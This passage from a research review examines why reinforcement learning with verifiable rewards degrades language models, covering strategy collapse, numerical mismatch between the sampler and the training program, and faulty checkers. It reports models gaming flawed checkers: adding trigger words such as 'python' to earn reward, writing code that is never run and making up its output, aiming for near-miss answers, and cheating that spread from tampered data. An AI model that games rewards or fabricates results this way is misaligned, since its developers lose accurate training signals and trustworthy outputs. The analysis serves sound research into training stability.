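A policy can solve each question with a single method if that method works. Dymetman's policy that nearly always wrote 000 was an extreme example. The capacity theorem does not rule this out for any of the benchmark scores that Huang, Xu and Li report. With γ at zero and the largest constant that the proof allows, a policy with 80% accuracy on 500 questions needs about 290 strategies in total. A policy with one strategy per question has 500, which meets the requirement at any accuracy up to about 89%. On the 30 questions of AIME, the limit is about 80%.

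The factor m, which makes the requirement look stricter, enters the proof through an assumption that the policy has barely moved. At the learning rate and answer lengths in the experiments, this means that the probability of any answer has changed by less than about 1%. A policy cannot go from four strategies to one under that condition. The two theorems therefore contradict each other when both apply. Huang, Xu and Li take the contradiction as proof that accuracy has to fall, but it is equally consistent with a policy that has moved far from its starting point and remains accurate.

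The concentration theorem has a related problem, because it assumes that one strategy has a higher average advantage than the others. The proof excludes ties on the grounds that they have zero probability, but ties are common with a yes-or-no reward, since two methods that always work have the same average advantage under GRPO. If one method is right more often than the other, concentrating on it makes the policy more accurate. Probability can also concentrate on one of two equally good methods because the policy samples it more often, as in the example with two correct solutions, but this doesn't reduce accuracy.

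The same applies to the team's third theorem, on divergence penalties. If the best strategy starts at 25% probability and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.01, a reward advantage of about 0.06 is still enough to give that strategy 99% of the probability. But when two strategies earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps them in their original proportions, which agrees with Dymetman.

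A remark in the proof describes a more plausible way for training to do harm. Fitness depends on all the training questions, so a general method such as brute-force calculation may displace a specialised one that only a few questions need. The policy would then lose reward on those questions, which should push it back towards the specialised method. This correction would not happen for test questions that need a method training rarely rewards.

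The theory also predicts that ordinary training will usually end in collapse. DeepSeek's run of 10,400 steps is hard to reconcile with this, unless changing the reference policy during the run prevented the concentration.

### What the experiments add

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. In them, collapsed models had become harder to prompt into using particular methods. The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, also acts directly on methods. DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests four methods for each training question, and the policy samples a separate group of answers for each method. An added penalty compares how much the log-probability of correct answers has grown for each method since the start of training. It holds back the method with the most growth and supports those that have fallen behind.

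Mesh Learning avoided the collapse and scored higher than the baselines on every benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four attempts. The baseline is the best of the other training methods without the suggested strategies, except for Phi-4-mini and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the comparison includes only GRPO and DAPO.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Best baseline | Mesh Learning |
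|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 62.5 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2026 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 64.8 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, AIME 2026 | not given | 25.0 | 33.3 |

The large gains on AIME are uncertain, because a difference of 13.4 points amounts to four questions and sampling alone can give each score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points. Gains on the larger benchmarks are smaller. Adding the suggested methods to the baselines, without the balancing penalty, brought little or no improvement, so better prompts do not explain the result. KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, which limit how far the policy moves without regard to strategies, did not prevent the collapse. This is the best support for the view that losing strategies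 contributes to the decline. But the balancing penalty also further reinforces some correct answers, which might stabilise training for a different reason.

An example in the paper points to a different kind of failure, in which the collapsed model had a working method but did not carry it out correctly. The models had to find the eighth term of a geometric sequence, which is 243/625. The collapsed model calculated the term directly and reached the correct fraction, 273375/703125, but then simplified it to 9/25. A model trained with Mesh Learning used the same method, reached the same fraction and simplified it correctly. A lack of strategies does not explain the collapsed model's error, though one example cannot settle the matter.

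Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was an exception to the pattern of collapse. Huang, Xu and Li explain that the capacity theorem does not apply there, because the questions share the same four answer letters and γ is close to 1. This is consistent with the theorem, but it is a strange reason for accuracy to hold up, because shared letters only make it harder to infer the question from the answer, which has no obvious bearing on whether one method is enough to solve the question.

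The collapses occurred with several algorithms, but the runs shared more than the tendency to concentrate. All of them gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the required box, so the reward was not strictly correct. In a group with no correct answers, a boxed wrong answer would get a positive advantage if others had no box. The team also generated answers and computed updates with separate programs, which can cause numerical errors of a kind that has produced similar collapses elsewhere. Mesh Learning stayed stable with the same software and format reward, so neither was enough to cause a collapse. They could still have been necessary, with Mesh Learning's balancing penalty protecting the policy against them.

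### Differences between training and test questions

Even with a perfect checker, a model's score on held-out questions can fall while its accuracy on the training questions keeps rising, if the held-out questions come from a different distribution. Narrowing makes this more likely, because the methods the model stops using during training may be the ones the held-out questions require. There is little direct evidence for this, and Huang, Xu and Li's theorems do not cover the case because they assume that training and test questions come from the same distribution.

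Lin tested some of the Python-trained models on C++ problems. The average score was 17.8% after three ordinary campaigns and 16.0% after five. There is no C++ score for the untrained model, so these figures cannot show whether training helped or hurt. A second test used programming problems in languages other than English, but every model scored about zero, so it cannot be used to measure a change.

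The C++ results are more informative about the supposed collapse. After ten ordinary campaigns, one model scored 0.9% on the Python training distribution but solved 22.3% of the C++ problems. Four such models averaged 9% on Python and 21% on C++. If training had overwritten their general programming knowledge, both scores should have been very low. Either the Python scores happened to be taken at a bad moment, or something specific to Python went wrong, such as how the models presented their programs.

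Two held-out Python evaluations of models trained for five campaigns also gave conflicting results, one suggesting severe damage and the other a substantial gain. On the first, the models averaged 12.3%, compared with 25.0% for the untrained model and 37.7% for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. On the second, they averaged 41.5%, above the larger model's 34.2%. The evaluations used different question sets, and Lin warns against comparing their numbers directly, but a general loss of ability should have lowered both scores.

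A shift between training and test questions is an unlikely explanation for the decline in the Tencent run, because both policies had the same training data and test, and only the one trained with the rule declined. Any narrowing caused by reinforcement learning in general should have affected the other policy as well. The rule could still have narrowed its policy faster, because it accepted fewer wordings. Pass@k curves for both policies would have helped to test this, but Su and colleagues do not give them.

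## The view that numerical errors in the training system cause the decline

A run can decline even if the checker is accurate and the policy still has several ways to solve each question, because the updates can be wrong. Most large training systems generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. Both programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Each update therefore changes a policy slightly different from the one that generated the answers. Experiments provide good evidence that this training-inference mismatch can ruin a run, but it is much less clear how many of the recorded declines it explains.

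### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) has an example in a 4-bit format with no value between 2 and 3. In this format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because 2.5 rounds to 2 both times. Models usually run in 16-bit formats with much smaller rounding errors, but each token takes billions of operations.

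The sampler, the program that generates answers, produces one token at a time. The training program receives finished answers and processes all their tokens in parallel, so it groups its sums differently. The two programs also tend to use different kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on the graphics chip. Even the same kernel can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

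*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the per-token gap as

δ = ln π_train − ln π_sampler

where π_train and π_sampler are the probabilities that the two programs give the same token after the same text. The importance ratio is π_train / π_sampler, or e^δ, so it equals 1 when the programs agree. In one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap was small, but the largest gap in a batch sometimes came close to 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In another example, Qwen3-8B had written "The problem states", and the sampler's most likely next token was "that". The training program instead gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break.

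The gap is much larger in mixture-of-experts models. At each layer of these models, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When the choice between experts is close, a tiny rounding difference can change it, so the two programs may use different experts for the same token. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in a model with 24 layers. The programs chose different experts in 3.7 layers on average, and they chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions tested. The team also compared the two programs' log-probabilities, using about 1.5 million pairs from the mixture-of-experts model and a similar number from a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. The two values differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of pairs for the mixture-of-experts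 model and in 0.003% for the dense one.

Routing does not explain the whole difference. Where the programs chose the same experts in every layer, 4.51% of pairs still differed by more than 0.5, compared with 18.48% where they chose different experts in at least seven layers. Some of the remaining difference may come from different routing of earlier tokens, which also affects later calculations.

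A gap also opens when the sampler has older weights than the training program, because the system makes several updates from one batch or the sampler keeps generating while training continues. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) therefore splits the total gap into two parts. The numerical discrepancy is the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities at the sampler's weights, and the policy lag is the change in the training program's log-probability since the sampler last received new weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that making the two programs numerically consistent does not remove the gap caused by old weights.

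### How a small gap biases the updates

Marek and Ryabinin argue that part of the numerical error is persistent, and they call this part "drift". If the error were only random noise, its effects would largely cancel out over many updates.

Suppose that the policy chooses between tokens A and B, and that every answer has the same positive advantage, so there is no reason to prefer either token. If the sampler and the training program both give each token a probability of 50%, the updates in favour of A and B balance out. But if numerical error makes the sampler choose A 60% of the time, more of the updates favour A, and A becomes more likely. With a fixed sampler, this would stop once the training program also gave A a probability of 60%. In practice, the sampler receives the new weights after each update, and if its numerical error still favours A, the probability of A keeps rising.

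The general formula splits the average update after a given piece of text into two terms:

average update = mean(R) · mean(s) + Cov(R, s)

Here R is the reward or advantage, and s is the gradient of the token's log-probability in the training program. All averages are over the sampler's tokens. The covariance is the useful signal, because it depends on which tokens lead to better results. The first term is the drift, which is zero when the two programs assign the same probabilities, because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples.

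GRPO's advantages also average zero, but only over the group of answers to a question. The expected advantage is positive after a promising start to an answer and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at the points where there is something to learn. Marek and Ryabinin tested this account by perturbing the sampler's weights. Training was least stable with plain rewards of 1 and 0, which make the average reward positive, and most stable with group-centred rewards. This matches the prediction, although the perturbation was artificial.

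### An experiment that removes the mismatch

The strongest evidence comes from VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The VeXact team used the same model code and kernels in both programs and fixed the order of additions in every sum. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used sampler. Both runs used the same mathematics questions and rewards. They also both used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither PPO's clipping nor old weights could affect the comparison.

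The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534. The training reward is the more reliable measure because AIME has only 30 questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model was also much more stable with VeXact.

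The result shows that numerical mismatch can make performance rise and then fall severely, even when the reward function and the data stay the same. The decline also differs from strict over-optimisation, because the reward used in training fell along with the validation score.

The team found a similar pattern with GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch. Some systems recompute the denominator of the clipping ratio in the training program, while others take it from the sampler, which the paper calls "bypass". With VeXact the two values are the same, and the training reward of the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to roughly 0.4 but did not collapse. VeXact was also more stable with two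 other random seeds, another question set and a small Llama model.

Recomputation fails because it puts the wrong probability in the denominator. The resulting error differed between tokens with positive and negative advantages, so it skewed the updates. Bypass uses the right denominator, but the gradient still comes from the training program. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in that program without raising it in the sampler, which generates the answers.

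To check this, the team measured how each token's probability changed during the first 10 steps of a run on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With vLLM, 17.3% of the changes went in the opposite direction to the token's advantage, compared with none with VeXact. This supports the explanation, but the figure does not account for the size of the changes. Many probabilities barely move in one update, and rounding alone could decide the direction of those changes. The measurement also covers only the first 10 steps, so it does not show how much these errors contributed to a decline hundreds of steps later.

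### Objective-level hacking

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, describe the same bias as a change in what training optimises. Let J be the intended objective and X a token's contribution to it, which is its advantage times the PPO ratio, scaled by the number and length of the answers. Let ρ be the importance ratio. Drawing tokens from the sampler instead of the training program makes each one appear 1/ρ times as often. Since 1/ρ averages 1 over the training program's own tokens, the objective becomes approximately

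J′ = J + Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

The added term is large when the sampler overrepresents tokens with positive advantages and underrepresents those with negative ones. In the example with two tokens, suppose A now has an advantage of 1 and B has an advantage of −1. With equal probabilities, the intended objective is 0. Because the sampler chooses A 60% of the time, the actual objective is 0.2. The difference is the covariance.

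Dong and colleagues call the pursuit of this extra term "objective-level hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. It can happen even with a perfect checker, because the unintended incentive arises after the checker has graded the answers. Clipping can also create such an incentive. It gives some tokens a weight of zero, and if those tokens are not a random selection, the objective changes in a consistent direction.

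The formula shows that the objective is biased, but not that the gap must grow. When the sampler overrepresents a token with a positive advantage, the extra term raises the token's probability in the training program, which would narrow the gap if the sampler stayed the same. If the advantage is negative, the extra term widens the gap. The claim that training amplifies its own mismatch therefore depends on the experiments.

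Most of these experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 16 answers to each of 128 problems per step and four updates from each batch. The team first varied GRPO's upper clipping bound between 0.2 and 0.28. The mismatch grew faster with tighter clipping, even though clipping affected fewer than four tokens in a thousand. GSPO, which clips whole answers, showed no abnormal growth, although it clipped about 15% early in training. The amount of clipping therefore matters less than which tokens it affects. However, GSPO also collapsed in the strategy-collapse experiments.

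The team then distorted the stable GSPO run by changing the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1. Multiplying the weight by 1.2, 2 or 3 made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Setting the weight to zero had a similar effect. Performance also deteriorated, and going back to earlier checkpoints or changing the data did not prevent a collapse. But the mismatch did not grow abnormally when the team multiplied every token's weight by independent random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, even though this noise was about as large as the consistent 20% bias that had been harmful.

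These interventions are good evidence that biased token weights can destabilise training. They are weaker evidence that the growing mismatch then causes the decline, because the biased weights could damage the policy directly and increase the mismatch as a side effect. Dong and colleagues found that the mismatch rose before entropy or the size of the gradients looked unusual, which fits their account but does not prove it. They also say that their theory does not fully explain collapse.

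### Whether the mismatch grows by itself

Studies disagree about whether numerical mismatch stays constant during training, partly because they examine different models. Dong and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation of the importance ratio, which rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model but barely changed in a 7-billion-parameter dense model over the same number of updates, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. In *FP8-RL*, an NVIDIA report on sampling with 8-bit numbers, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Accuracy nevertheless held up in their mixture-of-experts runs, which used an importance-sampling correction, so a growing mismatch does not always lead to a decline.

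Li and colleagues found that the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token while the policy lag grew a hundredfold. In their account, the lag compounds because old weights bias the update, the biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, and the larger distance increases the next bias. Numerical discrepancy lacks this feedback and biases each update by about the same amount. However, their runs lasted only 40 steps and used dense models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they could have missed slower growth in the discrepancy.

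A dense model can also develop a growing mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the dense Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and saw the mismatch rise sharply at about step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. They conclude that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. But as they define it, their measure sums the log-probability differences over a whole answer before taking the absolute value, so longer answers can increase it even if the gap per token stays the same. Answers had already tripled in length around step 110, which could explain some of the growth but not why the sharp rise came at about step 300.

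### The disagreement over remedies

The most direct correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by π_train / π_sampler to make up for tokens that are sampled too often or too rarely. But a few tokens can have very large ratios. If a token has a probability of 1% in the sampler and 50% in the training program, its update is multiplied by 50. Yu and colleagues found that, in a trained mixture-of-experts model, the exact correction raised their upper bound on the squared error of the gradient more than twentyfold compared with no correction.

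Most systems therefore use truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio, often at 2. The cap brings back some bias. A token's ratio depends on its probability as well as on the disagreement between the programs, so a fixed cap mainly affects uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues instead set the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the probability the training program assigns to the token. The cap is then 3.07 for a token at 10% and 1.23 for one at 90%.

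They compared several remedies on three mixture-of-experts models after training on GSM8K. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs for each trained model.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
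| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Cap that depends on probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| Higher-precision 16-bit format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |

The uncorrected runs all ended slightly above the untrained model, so mismatch probably limited the gains here but did not cause a collapse. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A badly chosen correction did far more damage. With a fixed cap of 1.13, which truncated about as many tokens as the team's own method, the first model's average accuracy fell to 8.9%. This supports the claim that systematically biased weights can ruin a policy, although here the correction introduced the bias.

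Other studies found larger benefits from importance sampling. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model with an 8-bit sampler. Without the correction, its accuracy fell noticeably behind that of an ordinary 16-bit run, but with the correction capped at 2, it followed that run closely. In the VeXact experiments, combining the same cap with a rule that discarded answers with too much total mismatch kept the reward close to that of the matched run. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that only the version with a cap on individual tokens prevented the collapse, while several other forms of importance sampling just postponed it and sometimes made it worse.

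Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, removes the drift directly by subtracting the average gradient under the sampler, without using ratios. It works well against numerical error but less well against old weights, as Li and colleagues confirmed on an arithmetic puzzle. After 40 steps with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 46.5%, up from 8.2%. With an 8-bit sampler, it scored 26.4% without a correction and 46.5% with score centering. With a sampler that kept its original weights throughout, it scored 0.2% without a correction, 12.2% with score centering, and 32.0% with both score centering and importance sampling. The best correction therefore depends on where the mismatch comes from.

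Another approach is to reduce the mismatch at its source by switching from BF16, the usual 16-bit format, to FP16, which is eight times finer over the range that both cover. But Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they switched to FP16. Either a much smaller mismatch can still cause a collapse, or mismatch was not the main cause of theirs. They had no matched run like VeXact's to show which. Exact agreement removes the numerical error completely, but it requires slower kernels.

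For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the sampler used and makes the training program use the same ones. This removes the largest known amplifier of the mismatch, but some differences remain even when the routes agree. Avoiding very low precision in the router also helps. Qiu and colleagues found more mismatch with an 8-bit router than with a 16-bit one, but little difference between 16 and 32 bits.

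Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as one of optimisation and lower the learning rate. Cutting it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low but slowed learning, so they designed a schedule that lowers the rate only later. It halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The length of the interval depends on when answers suddenly become longer. Their reason is a bound on how far the actual gradient can be from the intended one:

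‖actual gradient − intended gradient‖ ≤ C·T²

where T is the length of the answer and C depends on the largest mismatch and gradient for a single token. Tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge in length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only delayed it. An 8-billion-parameter model did best with 160 steps. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so it may not apply to others.

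If bias is the main cause of the collapse, as Marek and Ryabinin, and also Dong and colleagues, argue, a lower learning rate might only delay it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, cutting the rate to a tenth reduces the damage from random noise a hundredfold per step, but it reduces both useful progress and the main effect of bias tenfold. Li and colleagues found something like this delay with a sampler that used outdated weights, where halving the rate produced the same path at half the speed. Zhang and colleagues' sampler received new weights after every update, however, and their slower run did not simply follow the same path more slowly. Noise may therefore have played a larger part in their collapse.

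### What numerical errors leave unexplained

Mismatch alone does not explain why performance at Tencent declined with the rule-based reward but not with the learned checker. Rounding errors affected both policies, unless Su and colleagues changed the software between runs. Mismatch also does not obviously explain why the multi-subject score started to fall before the mathematics score.

The reward could still affect the mismatch indirectly, because it influences how long answers become and how confident the policy is. The rule might have led to longer answers and therefore larger errors. But the Tencent policy was a dense model, and its answers may have been limited to 1,024 tokens, as in the main experiments. At that limit, Zhang and colleagues' bound would be 64 times smaller than at their own limit of 8,192, other things being equal. This remains speculative because Su and colleagues did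 not report the gap between the two programs.

Mismatch also does not explain the cases in which a policy learns a particular shortcut. In *Countdown-Code*, the spread of cheating depended on the tampered solutions in the fine-tuning data, and numerical errors may have been present with or without them.

Many runs also tolerate some mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 800 steps with a mildly quantized sampler (one with reduced numerical precision), without correcting for the mismatch, and training stayed stable. They struggled to find realistic settings where the mismatch was severe enough to reveal differences between the best remedies. But the VeXact team's standard run used a closely related model with an ordinary 16-bit sampler, and its performance declined after 280 steps. The two runs differed in their training questions and other settings, and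 nobody has shown which difference made the mismatch harmful.

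## Which checker errors do damage: experiments with deliberately faulty checkers

The first explanation attributes the decline to checkers accepting wrong answers, and the second to checkers rejecting correct ones. Researchers can compare the two by adding known errors to an accurate checker, training a policy against the faulty version, and using the original to measure true correctness. The experiments so far suggest that accepting wrong answers is more harmful, but mainly when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

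### Random errors and the speed of training

The simplest faulty checker makes its errors by chance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do under GRPO. The result depends on the factor by which, according to Gupta and Joshi, such errors weaken the training signal:

J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

A checker that accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Let w be the share of a policy's answers to a question that are wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, it changes at the rate

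dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. Training removes wrong answers if J is positive, has no effect on average if J is zero, and removes correct answers if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

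Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If the two error rates are equal, the formula gives exactly double at 50% accuracy, where σ is 0.5 with or without the errors. At 90% accuracy, the errors raise σ from 0.30 to 0.46, and the policy learns at a third of the normal speed. A run with a noisy checker can therefore seem to have levelled off at a lower accuracy when it is still improving.

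In this model, correctness cannot rise and then fall if the error rates are fixed, because J would have to change sign partway through training. A decline like Tencent's would require the error rates to change as the policy's answers change. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this conclusion, but training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance, so a noisier checker permanently leaves more wrong answers.

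To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results at fixed rates. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, pass@1 on held-out problems had risen from 12.8% to 20.8% without errors and to 18.6% with a J of 0.7. It reached only 13.4% with a J of zero and fell to 0.16% with a J of −0.1. Each change was in the direction the theory predicts. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

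Rad and colleagues also tested two checkers with a J of 0.3. The one that rejected 70% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones led to a score of 16.0%, and the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers but rejected no correct ones led to 14.6%. They connect this difference with their results for late training, but those results predict the opposite, that progress is faster when the checker rejects no correct answers.

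The formula explains this better. At 13% accuracy, σ is 0.19 for the first checker and 0.44 for the second, so with large groups the policy trained with the first checker should learn more than twice as fast. Above 50% accuracy the order reverses, and random false rejections slow training more.

### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that training on mathematics tolerates many reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for all four answers to a randomly selected share of questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 5% and peaked at 75.85% without errors and 72.02% with 40% of rewards reversed. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

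Most of the improvement did not depend on checking answers, however. In another run, the program only counted 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", and ignored whether the answer was right. That policy still peaked at 70.21%. Accurate checking added only 5.6 points over this run, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of them, or about two-thirds. Llama-3.1-8B, which improved less to begin with, was also less robust to errors.

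*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found a similar threshold on short Python tasks. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 374 tasks and reversed all test results for a random share of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of 0.890, the score without reversals. It fell by two points at 30% and much further at 40%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point.

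Reversing every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error because it changes only the sign of each advantage. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20%, the average advantage keeps its correct sign and 60% of its size. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. But if the checker rejects only one of them, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

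At an error rate of 10%, reversing individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite and reversed whole questions because they expected errors in individual answers to have little effect on final performance.

### Wrong answer keys

Random errors also vary between the policy's attempts at the same question, but a rule with a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time. It rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is never positive for that question.

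Shao and colleagues had earlier reported that training entirely on incorrect reference answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, suggesting that such errors do little harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of those supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were correct. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to clean the dataset, and removed 16.4% of it.

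Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 questions that remained. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with correct reference answers, and no better than when any boxed answer earned the reward. When only 10% of the answers in the data were wrong, accuracy was still 1.5% lower than with correct ones. When the reference answers were random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. The model's answers almost never match a random number, so most groups give no signal, but an occasional wrong answer that does match gets a very large advantage.

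The wrong reference answers came from the same base model, so they were easy for it to reproduce. The average reward was 149% higher than in training on correct answers. A high reward during training can therefore mean that the model is being rewarded for mistakes it already makes.

These results do not directly contradict those of Lv and colleagues, because the errors differ. Reversing a reward gives credit to every wrong answer to a question, whereas a wrong reference answer gives credit to only one wrong answer. This may be why a policy trained entirely on wrong reference answers still scored above the untrained model on a single attempt, while Lv and colleagues' policy collapsed when half of its rewards were reversed. The experiments also started from different models, and Zhu and Kang's was already specialised in mathematics.

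*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes correcting for random errors when their rates are known. The first correction replaces the reward r with (r − a)/J, where a is the false acceptance rate. This is the only estimate that equals the true reward on average. With a at 0.25 and J at 0.5, an accepted answer counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as −0.5. If the error rates are the same for all questions, this correction has no effect under GRPO, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged.

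Zhu and Kang tested the second correction, which adjusts the update instead of the reward, and gave it the true error rates. It did not help consistently, which is unsurprising because an average error rate doesn't identify which reference answers are wrong.

Natural errors caused the same problem in a task that required translating questions into database queries. Of 600 training examples from a widely used dataset, 372 needed correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is the best evidence here that checker errors matter for large models and real data. However, the comparison uses final scores, so it shows that the models improved less, not that their performance declined during training.

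### Errors that follow a pattern

Answer keys contain whatever mistakes their writers made, so Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, to control the mistakes exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo 3 7B for 500 steps with DAPO, using new questions at every step so that the models could not memorise the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 new sums.

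| Checker error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
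| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker consistently rejected correct answers that used a particular format, it only delayed learning, because the policies stopped using that format. This was true even when it rejected every answer in English. At first, it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen soon switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified its answers as English, and both models then learned to add.

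Egashira and colleagues also describe the effect of random errors as a delay. With the higher error rates, OLMo was still 6 to 14 points behind after 500 steps, so calling the effect a delay for that model assumes it would later catch up, which the experiment did not show.

Systematic false acceptances did more damage. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, so training was saturated. Performance plateaued rather than declined, because a policy that aims for an approximate answer still has to do most of the arithmetic.

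The two trigger words had very different effects because the policies associated them with different ways of answering. After "Certainly", the policies usually solved the problem as before. After "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. In one example, the correct sum was 79.637, but the policy reported −33.054.

Much of Qwen's improvement to 64.3% with "Certainly" may have come from sampling less randomly rather than from better arithmetic. Sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

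### Which habits are harmful

To predict whether a trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage comes from the accurate checker. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 1/3, while a phrase that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −1/3.

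The team collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers and used about 60 of them, training a separate policy for each. In each run, the checker accepted any answer that contained that run's phrase. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared during training and did no harm.

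The phrase "reason step by", for example, appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy ended up repeating its instructions, and accuracy fell to 2%. The phrase "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. That policy reached 89% accuracy. One could not have predicted so large a difference from the initial error rate alone. The result also fits Moya and colleagues' finding that a wrongly accepted answer spreads more easily when it is already common.

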